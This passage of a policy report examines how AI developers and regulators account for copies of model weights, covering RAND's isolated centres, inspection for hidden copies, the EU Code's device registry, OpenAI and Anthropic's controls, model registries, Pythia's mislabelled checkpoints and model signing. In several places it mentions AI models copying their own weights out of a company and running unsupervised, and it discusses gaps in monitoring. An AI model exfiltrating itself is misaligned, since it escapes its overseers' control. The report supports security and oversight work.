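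Isolation makes these centres less flexible, because connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people may enter. Researchers couldn't use one to fine-tune a model or try out new tools, so they would need another copy elsewhere. A company that frequently changes the programs running its models would also struggle to use one. RAND accepts that these restrictions make the centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

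RAND's centres and the Task Force's enclaves keep copies of the weights in a few known places, where a company can count them. They do not reduce the number of copies to one, because each additional centre needs its own copy, which has to be transferred there. RAND has so far proposed a strategy and recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so there is no operating record to judge it by.

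### Proving that there is no other copy

The Task Force lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. A foreign government would have even less reason to trust such a certificate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier paper by Aaron Scher and Thiergart, considers how rival states, such as the United States and China, could check that each was keeping an agreement.

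If the agreement requires safety monitoring on every running copy of a powerful model, inspectors must know about all the running copies and check that each is monitored. Checking the copies on a list is fairly simple. An inspector visits the site, computes the content hash and compares it with the one in the register.

Showing that the list is complete is much harder, because it requires ruling out copies everywhere else. The laboratory's model would fit on a single 2-terabyte drive. An inspector who searches a hundred buildings and finds nothing could still have missed a copy elsewhere. The inspector also depends on the host government for access, and that government may be hiding a copy.

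Scher and Thiergart propose restricting where the weights can go instead of searching for copies. If the weights never leave the data centre that trained them, or a small number of monitored sites, inspectors know where every running copy must be. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to monitor all use of a model.

The argument works only if monitoring begins before the weights exist. If inspectors arrive a month after training ends, they can't rule out that someone made a copy in that month. The security must also hold against the people running the building, including the developer and the host state, whereas most security systems assume that the owner wants to keep the weights in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could work together on the security, and in late 2024 they rated the approach as moderately feasible within one to five years. Every drive that leaves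 an enclave under the Task Force's rules would weaken the proof, unless inspectors could follow it from one site to the other.

They discuss three other approaches, each with a serious weakness:

- **Encrypted weights.** Only particular chips could decrypt them, so a copy elsewhere would be useless. But those chips may not be secure enough against a state that has them in its possession.
- **A missing piece.** A monitored data centre would do a small part of the model's calculations, such as one layer, and no copy could run without it. This is speculative, and fails if someone can reproduce the missing part.
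- **Control of the chips.** If inspectors supervised nearly all the world's AI chips, a hidden copy would have nowhere to run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to six years, and think it probably infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, describes a newer design that checks the work of the chips in more detail. The operator commits to records of what its machines did, and inspectors then check a random sample. The records can tie each run of a model to particular hardware at a particular time. They are strong evidence about the monitored machines, but they would not show a copy running somewhere else.

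Evidence about hidden copies may have to come from people, because an engineer who made a secret copy, or heard about one, can reveal what no search of the declared sites would find. Scher and Thiergart propose protecting whistleblowers, for instance by guaranteeing them asylum, and letting inspectors interview staff in neutral places. They think both could be ready in under a year, far sooner than most of the technical measures.

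Governments could also watch for the effects of a hidden copy. Wide use of a powerful model should noticeably change a country's economy or military. But Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect, and a government that kept a secret copy might well want it for those purposes.

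## The EU Code of Practice: a register of every device and location

Inspectors may never be able to prove that a government has no hidden copy of a model, but a regulator can require a company to record where it keeps its weights. The European Union comes close to requiring this in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

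The Code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out its safety and security rules in ten commitments. These apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose misuse or failure could do serious harm across the EU. The sixth commitment covers security, and Appendix 4 lists its measures.

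### Who signed, and what signing means

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its obligations, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The Commission accepted that they might need extra time for the security measures.

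The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The security rules apply to only a few of these companies, because most don't make models with systemic risk.

Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta said the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign, so if it has a model with systemic risk and hasn't published the weights, it has to explain how it protects them.

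### Twelve copies, eleven entries

Appendix 4.2 sets signatories the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". To meet it, they keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where they store these parameters (the weights).

Neither RAND's security levels nor the SL5 standard includes a rule this close to a copy register. But the registry lists only devices and locations, even though the objective is about copies. Suppose the two copies at the hypothetical laboratory's training site are on the same storage array. The laboratory then has twelve stored copies on eleven devices. If an engineer puts another copy on that array, the registry is still correct, and nobody has a reason to ask who made it or why.

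The Code also doesn't require the registry to name an owner, a purpose, an approver or an expiry date. It requires only two of the nine fields in the example entry for the research copy, the device and the location.

A strict regulator could object that a list of devices doesn't give accountability over copies. The regulator could point out that signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and that the appendix requires measures that "achieve" the objective. A company could reply that the appendix names the registry as the way to achieve it. The company's reading will probably prevail in practice, because an official can easily check whether a registry exists.

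The word "stored" excludes the 500 copies loaded in the laboratory's processors. It includes checkpoints on disk, and also fine-tuned versions, because the chapter's definition of a model covers its different versions.

The phrase "all devices and locations" is not limited to the company's own premises. It includes a drive in transit with a courier, so the registry would cover the drives that the SL5 standard leaves uncounted. It also includes a customer's server that stores the weights, although the company would depend on the customer to report any backups.

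The Code may itself lead to copies of this kind. Signatories must give outside evaluators access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. They can do this through an online connection, but they may also transport the model to the evaluator or supply hardware to run it on.

"Unreleased" refers to the weights, so a company that sells access to a model without publishing its weights must list every device that stores them. The duty lasts until anyone can download the weights or the company has securely deleted them. Retiring a model doesn't end the duty while a backup remains, and a company can't be sure it has deleted a model unless it knows where all the copies were. The Code doesn't specify who has to publish the weights, so on a literal reading, the company's duty to protect them would end if a thief posted them online.

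### The measures around the registry

Appendix 4.2 has five other objectives, each with its own measure.

| Objective | Measure | Effect on copies |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Control access on every device that stores weights, and raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Copying between two managed devices raises no alert |
| Protect weights in storage and transport | Encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip | A stolen drive is useless without its key |
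| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep data when the power is off | No readable copy stays on a disk |
| Protect weights in use | Run models on processors that shield the data and can attest to what they are running, "as appropriate" | Covers loaded copies, which the registry omits |
| Keep people away from the machines | Restrict entry and regularly inspect sites for unauthorised people and devices | Could find an unlisted drive, but not an extra file on a listed server |

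The alerts and the registry both work device by device, so a researcher can make an extra copy on a managed server without setting off an alert or making the registry wrong. RAND tolerates such copies at SL2 but requires approval for each one at SL3. The Code doesn't require approval for individual copies or limit their number.

Signatories must limit the number of people with less restricted access to the weights, though the Code doesn't give a figure. They must also check at least every six months which people and programs have permission to use the weights. Neither requirement limits the number of copies.

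The Code also does not require reconciliation, so the registry depends on staff reporting every new device. The alerts would catch some omissions if the company had set them up before someone made the copy, but they would not reveal an old backup in a cupboard.

### Exemptions and room for manoeuvre

Each company sets its own Security Goal, specifying the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, almost the same as the attackers RAND wants companies to stop at SL3. Companies must also consider "other expected threat actors", but the Code doesn't explicitly mention foreign states. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

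A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would use the better, free model instead. As publicly available models improve, the registry requirement will stop applying to a company's older models. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. The exemption also doesn't account for other reasons to steal weights, such as learning how they were made.

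The comparison is between individual model versions, so an early checkpoint could be exempt while the finished model is not. A company that relied on this would have to keep testing its checkpoints to see when the exemption ended. Listing every storage device from the start would be simpler.

Companies may also replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective. For example, a company might encrypt each copy with a different key and log every request for a key, which would show who had opened which copy. That could give better accountability than a list of devices, but it would not reveal unencrypted copies. Companies may also phase in the measures as their models become more capable, so the registry need not exist when the first copies are made.

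### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission's AI Office holds these powers and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the Commission's preferred first step.

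The Commission first used the new powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity and the physical protection of their models. She said the main concern was how they stop people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In total, the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests, most of them about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission didn't name the companies.

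Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests followed incidents over the summer in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems.

The officials quoted in these reports did not mention the registry. But a company that had signed the Code would find it hard to answer a question about theft without describing its Appendix 4 measures, so the AI Office may already know which companies keep a registry.

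The incidents also exposed a legal gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that it is therefore unclear whether the Act's safety and security duties apply to a model that a company is still testing and doesn't intend to release.

The Code's security commitment, by contrast, covers a model's entire life, including development. That works well for a model the company later sells, because its earlier checkpoints are part of the same life. It is less convincing for a model the company never sells, because the Code is only a way of complying with the Act. The SL5 Task Force expects companies to get more and more of the value of their best models from internal use, so the weights most worth stealing may have the weakest legal protection.

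### What an inspector could learn from the registry

The registry is internal, which is sensible because a thief would find it very useful. The AI Office doesn't receive it automatically. Before putting a model on the market, a company sends the office a report describing its Security Goal and all its security measures. If the company has replaced the registry with something else, it has to justify the choice. The office would therefore learn that a registry exists, but not what is in it.

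The Commission could probably get the registry, because signatories must be able to show on request how they manage risks, and it can also make formal requests for information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing such a request is enough to incur a fine.

An official who obtained the hypothetical laboratory's registry would see eleven devices and their locations. The official could check whether the registry includes all six serving sites and the drives the laboratory sends between sites. If the laboratory later reported a theft, the registry would help investigators decide where to look. The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious security breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved.

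An official reading the register would not learn how many copies each device holds, who made them or whether the laboratory still needs them. The Code also doesn't require companies to keep old entries, so a drive that was wiped or lost last month may no longer be listed. Nor can the register be used to find a device that nobody entered.

Finding such a device would require a search. The Commission lists its powers as requesting information, getting access to a model to test it, ordering companies to reduce risks, imposing fines and restricting or recalling a model, but not searching a data centre. The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit as 36 staff. Employees may be a better source. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency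 requirements* describes a secure tool that people who work with AI companies can use to report possible violations. An engineer could use it to report a backup missing from the registry.

### California and the White House

California's SB 53, a state law passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Unlike the Code, it does not require a list of copies, so a developer could comply by describing its encryption and access rules without counting its copies.

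Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to keep a copy register would be binding. This may discourage companies from making specific promises. The law is also weaker than the Code on reporting theft, because unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

At the federal level, technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding", and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted it with the EU's rules. Each company can therefore presumably decide for itself whether to count the copies of its weights.

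## What AI developers say about who holds their weights

AI developers decide for themselves what to count and what to publish about their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have written about protecting their weights several times since 2023, in policies, risk reports and announcements of deals. They explain who may access the weights in more detail than where the weights are, and they don't say how many copies exist.

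### OpenAI: from two companies to a weapons laboratory

In an October 2023 report on the voluntary commitments it had made that July, OpenAI (2023) said it ran its most powerful models as services and did not distribute their weights "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft". Everyone else used the models through an API, an online connection that takes in a customer's text and returns the model's answer.

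The statement names both organisations that had the weights, but it doesn't give the number of copies. It would have been true whether Microsoft had one copy or a thousand. The phrase "most powerful" also leaves out weaker models, and OpenAI doesn't explain which models qualify.

At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval either company needed to deploy a model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI describes the board's work as specifically about deployment, so Microsoft could probably have made a backup or a test copy without asking the board.

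On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. In its own announcement, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another o-series model there, to be shared by researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the Trump administration and support US leadership.

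Eight days later, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments for a summit in Paris. In the paragraph on security, OpenAI mentions investments in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect research infrastructure and unreleased weights. That paragraph doesn't name the organisations that hold weights, so it can't be used to update the 2023 list.

Los Alamos National Laboratory reported on 28 August that o3 was running. By then, Venado was on the laboratory's classified network. By these accounts, the number of organisations holding the weights of a leading OpenAI model had grown from two to three in under two years.

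The 2023 sentence described OpenAI's practice at the time, and the company announced the new arrangement openly, so it had not broken a promise. But a published statement stays as it was, so someone who found the 2023 document in September 2025 would have got the wrong answer about who held the weights. A register would have gained an entry on the day the files arrived.

Commercial customers who use the API can share the copies of the weights at a serving site, so a thousand new customers may need no extra copy, or one more site if traffic grows. A government laboratory on a classified network presumably can't reach those sites, so it needs its own copy, as does every other customer in that position.

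A copy at a customer's site is also hard to retire. The January announcement did not specify which model Venado would run, and by August it was running o3. Whenever the customer moves to a newer model, somebody has to decide whether to delete the old files. The hypothetical laboratory could record an expiry date for the copy in its register, but it would need a contract that obliges the customer to delete the files and confirm the deletion.

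### Anthropic: approval from a second person

Anthropic has published more about its controls, which it groups into tiers called AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons.

In its non-binding October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it wanted to end permanent, high-level access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). Employees who needed the weights would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. They would then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights.

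In its May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 into practice, Anthropic described the approval rule, which it calls "two-party control", as working. The report lists the rule among the main additions in a set of more than 100 new controls. A second person approves the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

A system like this records a name, a reason and an approver for each request, which covers several fields of the sample register entry for the research copy. However, the employee is requesting access, and a copy made during that access can outlast it. If a researcher at the hypothetical laboratory gets permission for one afternoon and copies the model to a faster disk, the extra copy stays there after the permission ends. The log would show that the researcher had access and why, but someone would have to examine other records to discover the copy.

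RAND's SL3 is stricter on this point because it requires people to approve each copy, not just access. Anthropic describes its approver only as a second employee, though it has redacted some of the details.

Two-party control also applies to employees, but software makes many of the copies, including the checkpoints. The 2024 plans partly addressed this by requiring code review for production programs, so that a second person would see a change that sent weights somewhere new. One approval covers every checkpoint the program writes, though.

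### Slowing the way out

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems where weights are kept. In May 2025 it called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

The protection from a limit on transfer speed depends on the rate, which Anthropic doesn't give. At 1 gigabit per second, the hypothetical laboratory's 2-terabyte model could be copied out in about four and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 18 and a half days. RAND suggests limiting the total amount of data transferred, which would eventually stop a theft even if nobody were watching. A speed limit only delays a theft, so it is worth little unless a person or program is monitoring the traffic.

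To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was already flowing out of its systems, and it says this also improved its ability to detect problems. A first attempt at a copy register would probably have a similar effect, because the company would have to ask every team what it was storing.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes ten notable controls on weights. One blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Another lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems containing weights. These two controls should stop an engineer from copying weights to a private cloud account for convenience, but they would not stop the same engineer from making another copy on an approved server. SL2 and the EU Code leave the same gap.

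Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections don't cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These insiders include some of the people best placed to make that copy. The approval rule presumably makes theft harder for them too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences are good enough against them. Its policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control until an amendment in May 2025 widened the exclusion.

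RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic signed the EU Code, which also calls for companies to protect weights against insiders, so it may have made wider commitments elsewhere. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, also covers how it protects weights.

### Twelve combinations before any backups

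The February *Risk Report* has an appendix that Anthropic says "inventories the AI models we serve", which is the closest the company comes to a public inventory. The appendix sorts models into categories and lists the services each category runs on, with notes on the models' capabilities and how people use them.

Anthropic offered its three main commercial models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each of these four services stored one copy of each model, there would have been twelve copies, as many as the hypothetical laboratory has in total. The real number is probably much higher, because this count leaves out backups, checkpoints, older models and extra copies for services that run a model from more than one data centre. The appendix doesn't give enough information to estimate it.

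Government work added more locations here too. Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic trained further for national security customers, for example to refuse fewer legitimate requests, runs on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret work. Users need at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic said it did not monitor how they used the model. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's model on its own supercomputer, whereas Claude Gov's customers use a cloud company's machines. A cloud company can serve several agencies from one place, so this arrangement may need fewer copies of the weights.

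According to the May 2025 report, Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, including logs that an auditor can check, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. A company that followed these rules would know who had deployed Claude and when, but the published requirements don't include telling Anthropic how many copies the company stores.

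The February report also lists Claude models by release date, in 19 entries that go back to Claude 1. Someone disposing of old weights would also need to know which of those versions still exist as files, and on which disks.

### Logs of activity

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic says it will collect and centralise logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for this goal, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The policy describes such goals as public targets on which the company will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

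Copying a model's weights would presumably count as a critical activity. If it does, the logs could supply most of a copy register, because the current number of copies is the starting number, plus those made since, minus those deleted. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory starts its log with twelve copies, then records nine new ones and five deletions. It should now have sixteen. But if it overlooked an old backup at the start, it has seventeen, and the log's count will be one too low for as long as that backup exists. A complete log therefore depends on a thorough search at the start and on partners reporting what they copy and delete.

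The company's 2024 plans for ASL-3 include a comprehensive software inventory, which automated scans would create and staff would monitor regularly. The same method could find large weight files on the company's own servers, but the plans don't propose this.

Anthropic also considered a project that would have removed much of the need for copies. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of earlier targets, includes a February list of candidates for ambitious security research. One was a pilot in which everyone, including the company's own researchers and the staff training its models, would work through an API and never handle raw weights, so researchers could share a few central copies. Anthropic had to choose one to three projects, and by April it had started two others.

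One of the two was a small-scale test of working under extreme security, with isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototype environments and run real kinds of work in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. These would limit where copies can go, much like the SL5 Task Force's enclaves.

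The other project tests whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems. The company also began digitally signing all its internal traffic of model output, which has caught one rare and harmless error. The technique mainly defends against an attacker who secretly alters a model, but it could also support a register by confirming that a serving site is running the weights listed for it.

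The company will also soon have more locations to watch. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

The table compares the statements that deal most directly with weights. "Silent" means that the company doesn't mention the matter in that statement, though it may have an unpublished rule or list.

| Document and date | Who may reach the weights | Where the weights may be | Record of copies |
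|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summit statement, October 2023 | Other companies use the API | OpenAI and Microsoft, with no sites named | Silent |
| Anthropic, plans for ASL-3, October 2024 | Temporary access after a colleague approves | Silent | Silent on weights, but plans an inventory of software |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Approval from a second person, which expires | Restricted storage locations, not named, and partners with equivalent security | Silent, though it monitors access |
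| Anthropic, *Risk Report*, February 2026 | Approval from a second employee, on approved devices | Inside the security perimeter | A list of models and the services that run them |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, October 2026 | Partly redacted | Isolated environments planned for running models | Central records of critical activities, planned for January 2027 |

Both companies signed the EU Code, so each may well have an internal registry of the devices and locations where its weights are stored. There is less reason to keep the number of copies secret than to hide their locations, since a thief would learn little from knowing that there are, for example, 40 copies.

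### A rule, an audit and a count

A company can offer three kinds of evidence about copies of its weights, and they support different conclusions. A stated policy is the company's description of its own rules. An audited control is a rule that an outsider has tested. A measured count comes from checking the company's inventory against the copies actually found.

The hypothetical laboratory might require a second person's approval for anyone to copy weights. An auditor picks 25 requests from the past year and finds an approval for each. The security team then searches every server and finds fourteen stored copies, two more than the register lists. The stated policy, the audit result and the server count can all be correct, because the auditor examined only requests and whoever made the two extra copies never submitted one.

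Published evidence about weights is mostly policies, with some audits. OpenAI said in 2023 that outsiders audited its security program under SOC 2 Type 2, a widely used standard in which an independent examiner tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Anthropic has passed the same kind of audit and holds several other security certificates. It also had outside auditors examine its first design for ASL-3, and says they suggested important improvements. Audits are better evidence than a company's word, but an auditor normally tests the controls that a company has chosen to have, so an audit is unlikely to reveal how many copies of the weights exist if no control counts them.

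Anthropic says its security program draws on NIST's SP 800-53. It doesn't specify which controls it uses or whether it wrote "model weights" into the blank in CM-12.

In May 2025 Anthropic also said it still had to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Most companies have these, but they can make a register incomplete, because a team with an exception from the storage rules can keep a copy that a search based on those rules would miss.

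An incident in 2026 tested some of Anthropic's other statements. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies got hold of an API key through a security weakness. They then ran models that their jobs didn't call for, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

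Anthropic found that nobody had taken any weights. A copy register would not have helped, because the contractors used a model where it was already running and made no copy. The case still matters for how far to trust a company's assurances. Anthropic's monitoring had apparently missed the misuse for weeks, and its finding that no weights were taken has to rest on its logs, since a theft would have left the original files in place.

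Few outsiders see more than the published text. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and reviewed it (METR, 2026). Sabotage is a different subject from theft, but the two overlap because one of the eight routes to harm that Anthropic analyses in the February *Risk Report* is a model copying its own weights out of the company and running without supervision. A register would need to include that copy as much as one made by an employee.

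METR reviewed the sabotage report as of 11 February 2026, then a revised version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised one. METR said it would publish an updated review if the public text changed in some other way that materially affected its opinions.

However, a review of sabotage risk doesn't count copies of the weights. Anthropic warns in the February *Risk Report* that its investigations of strange model behaviour may miss subtler misalignment when there is no clear proof. Its plan for complete records also depends on monitoring. Anthropic has redacted part of its public account of the approval rule for weights, so outside readers can't tell whether the missing details would make that control look stronger or weaker.

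## Model registries and lineage tools: checking the record against the disks

To publish a measured count of its copies, a developer first has to count them. Many teams already have software that lists their models, which looks like a good place to start. MLflow, a widely used open-source program for managing machine-learning projects, includes a model registry, as does SageMaker, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running models.

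### What goes into a registry

MLflow numbers the models registered under the same name in order, starting with version 1. SageMaker does the same within each model group, as AWS's *Model Registry Models, Model Versions, and Model Groups* explains. If the hypothetical laboratory has registered its finished model as version 7 of "main-model", a program with permission can load it by that name and number, and nobody has to remember where the files are.

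MLflow also has aliases, which staff can move from one version to another. A program that serves users might always load whichever version has the alias "champion". To release version 8, an engineer moves the alias to it, and the program loads the new model the next time it checks the alias.

Version number 7 never moves to another model, but the files behind it can change. Databricks' *Model Version*, the reference page for a hosted edition of MLflow, describes a version record with a single field for the address of the model's source files. If a registry stores only an address, anyone who overwrites the files there changes version 7 without changing its number.

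A content hash would expose the change, but MLflow's description of its registry doesn't mention one. AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition* lists a similar field for SageMaker entries, the ETag, which Amazon's storage service gives to each stored file. When someone uploads a large file in pieces, its ETag depends on how the software divided it, so two identical files can have different ETags. This makes the ETag a poor way to recognise the same weights elsewhere. SageMaker does have a SHA-256 field for the packaged software that runs the model, so a laboratory using it could identify that software more reliably than the weights.

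A registry also holds much of the lineage record. MLflow links each version to the run (one recorded execution of a training program) that produced it, and a researcher can look up the run's settings and data if the program recorded them. SageMaker has optional fields for naming the base model and for marking an entry as a training checkpoint. The full chain for version 7 would lead back through the fine-tuning run to base model B-4, then to B-4's own training run and data. If the laboratory later found a flaw in B-4, it could use these links to list every model descended from B-4.

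Registries also have approval stages. AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* describes how a team can define the stages a model passes through from development to testing and production. Approval here means that a version is good enough to use. It doesn't authorize another copy, so one approval covers a version no matter how many sites the laboratory runs it at.

### Copies without an entry

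A registry contains only the versions that somebody submitted, so it has no record of unregistered checkpoints or of copies made to another disk with an ordinary copy command.

The usual advice doesn't close this gap. AWS's *Model inventory management*, an older guide kept for reference, calls for companies to register all models "deployed in production", which leaves out research copies and backups. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends monitoring versions of the weights, along with encryption, restricted access and secure servers. A company could monitor every version without knowing how many copies of each it had.

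Using the registry can create copies that it does not record. When a program loads version 7 by name from remote storage, the software normally downloads the files to the machine running the program, and they may stay on its disk. If ten engineers each do this on their own servers, the laboratory may have ten more stored copies while the registry still has only one entry for that version.

SageMaker comes closer to counting copies because it requires the model files to be in the same AWS region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) as the registry entry. A laboratory that registers version 7 in three regions therefore needs the files in all three, and has three entries to match. But a cloud storage service also stores each file redundantly on several devices, which the customer can't see or list. For files in the cloud, the laboratory can realistically count only addresses, and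 has to leave tracking the disks to the provider.

### Labels that did not match the weights

Even the entries a catalogue contains can be wrong. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the Pythia family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training so other researchers could study how models develop. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models to study when information inside a model begins to affect its answers.

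Before using any file, Xun computed a hash of its weights. Training changes the weights between checkpoints, so Xun required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash. The model Pythia-2.8B failed this check because files with different checkpoint labels held identical weights. Comparing file sizes or loading the files would not have revealed the problem, since all checkpoints of a model are the same size and each file held a working model. Xun set the bad files aside and used a version of the model that passed.

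Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the fault through five generations of the model's public folders. The first two generations had no noticeable problems. In the third, every checkpoint was a copy of the final one from the earlier generations. The fifth held two sets of files for the standard version of the model. One set had the same weights at every step, and the other contained the weights of a sister model. A researcher who compared an early checkpoint with a late one could have been comparing identical weights. Li reported that EleutherAI was fixing the files.

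Li mainly investigated a suspected error in the lineage record. The sister model was labeled as trained on a deduplicated collection of text, one with repeated documents removed, but some researchers suspected that EleutherAI had used the standard collection. Li restarted training from the published starting point, once with each collection, and measured how far the results were from the published checkpoints. No run reproduced them exactly, but the standard collection came closer in every experiment, though by small margins. In the most accurate pair of runs, the distance was 2.36 for the standard text and 2.63 for the deduplicated text. As a control, Li did the same with a much smaller Pythia model whose label nobody doubted, and there the deduplicated text came closer, as expected.

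Li calls this convincing but not conclusive, which seems fair. Checking this single link in a lineage record also took a lot of computing. A hash could not have checked the link, because the files were exactly the ones EleutherAI had published, and the doubt was about the data that went into them.

Pythia's weights are public, so the mix-up did no harm to security, but a similar one in a private catalogue could. Suppose a file that the hypothetical laboratory lists as version 6 actually holds version 7. If the laboratory retires version 7 and deletes every file with that label, the mislabelled copy survives. The laboratory could catch the mistake before the deletion by looking for entries with different version numbers and the same hash.

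### What a signature on a model shows

Hashes are useful only if the list of correct hashes is trustworthy. Model signing protects that list. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised a signature format that works with any type or size of model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

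1. A program computes the hash of every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and the configuration files.
2. It puts the hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. Anyone who receives the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

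If the check succeeds, the files have not changed since signing, and the signer had the private key. The recipient still has to know whose key to expect, since the format also accepts keys that no outside authority vouches for.

The manifest would suit a copy register because the laboratory could identify the whole set of files by putting a single hash of the manifest in the content hash field.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model was correct or unaltered before signing. Google (2025), which helped develop the method, says the guarantee assumes trustworthy training infrastructure. If somebody alters a model during training, the company will sign the altered version. Likewise, if EleutherAI had signed the mislabelled Pythia files, the signatures would have been valid.

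A signature doesn't help count the copies either. The signature file is copied along with the model, so all twelve of the laboratory's copies pass the check. A stolen copy would pass too, which might reassure a buyer that it was genuine.

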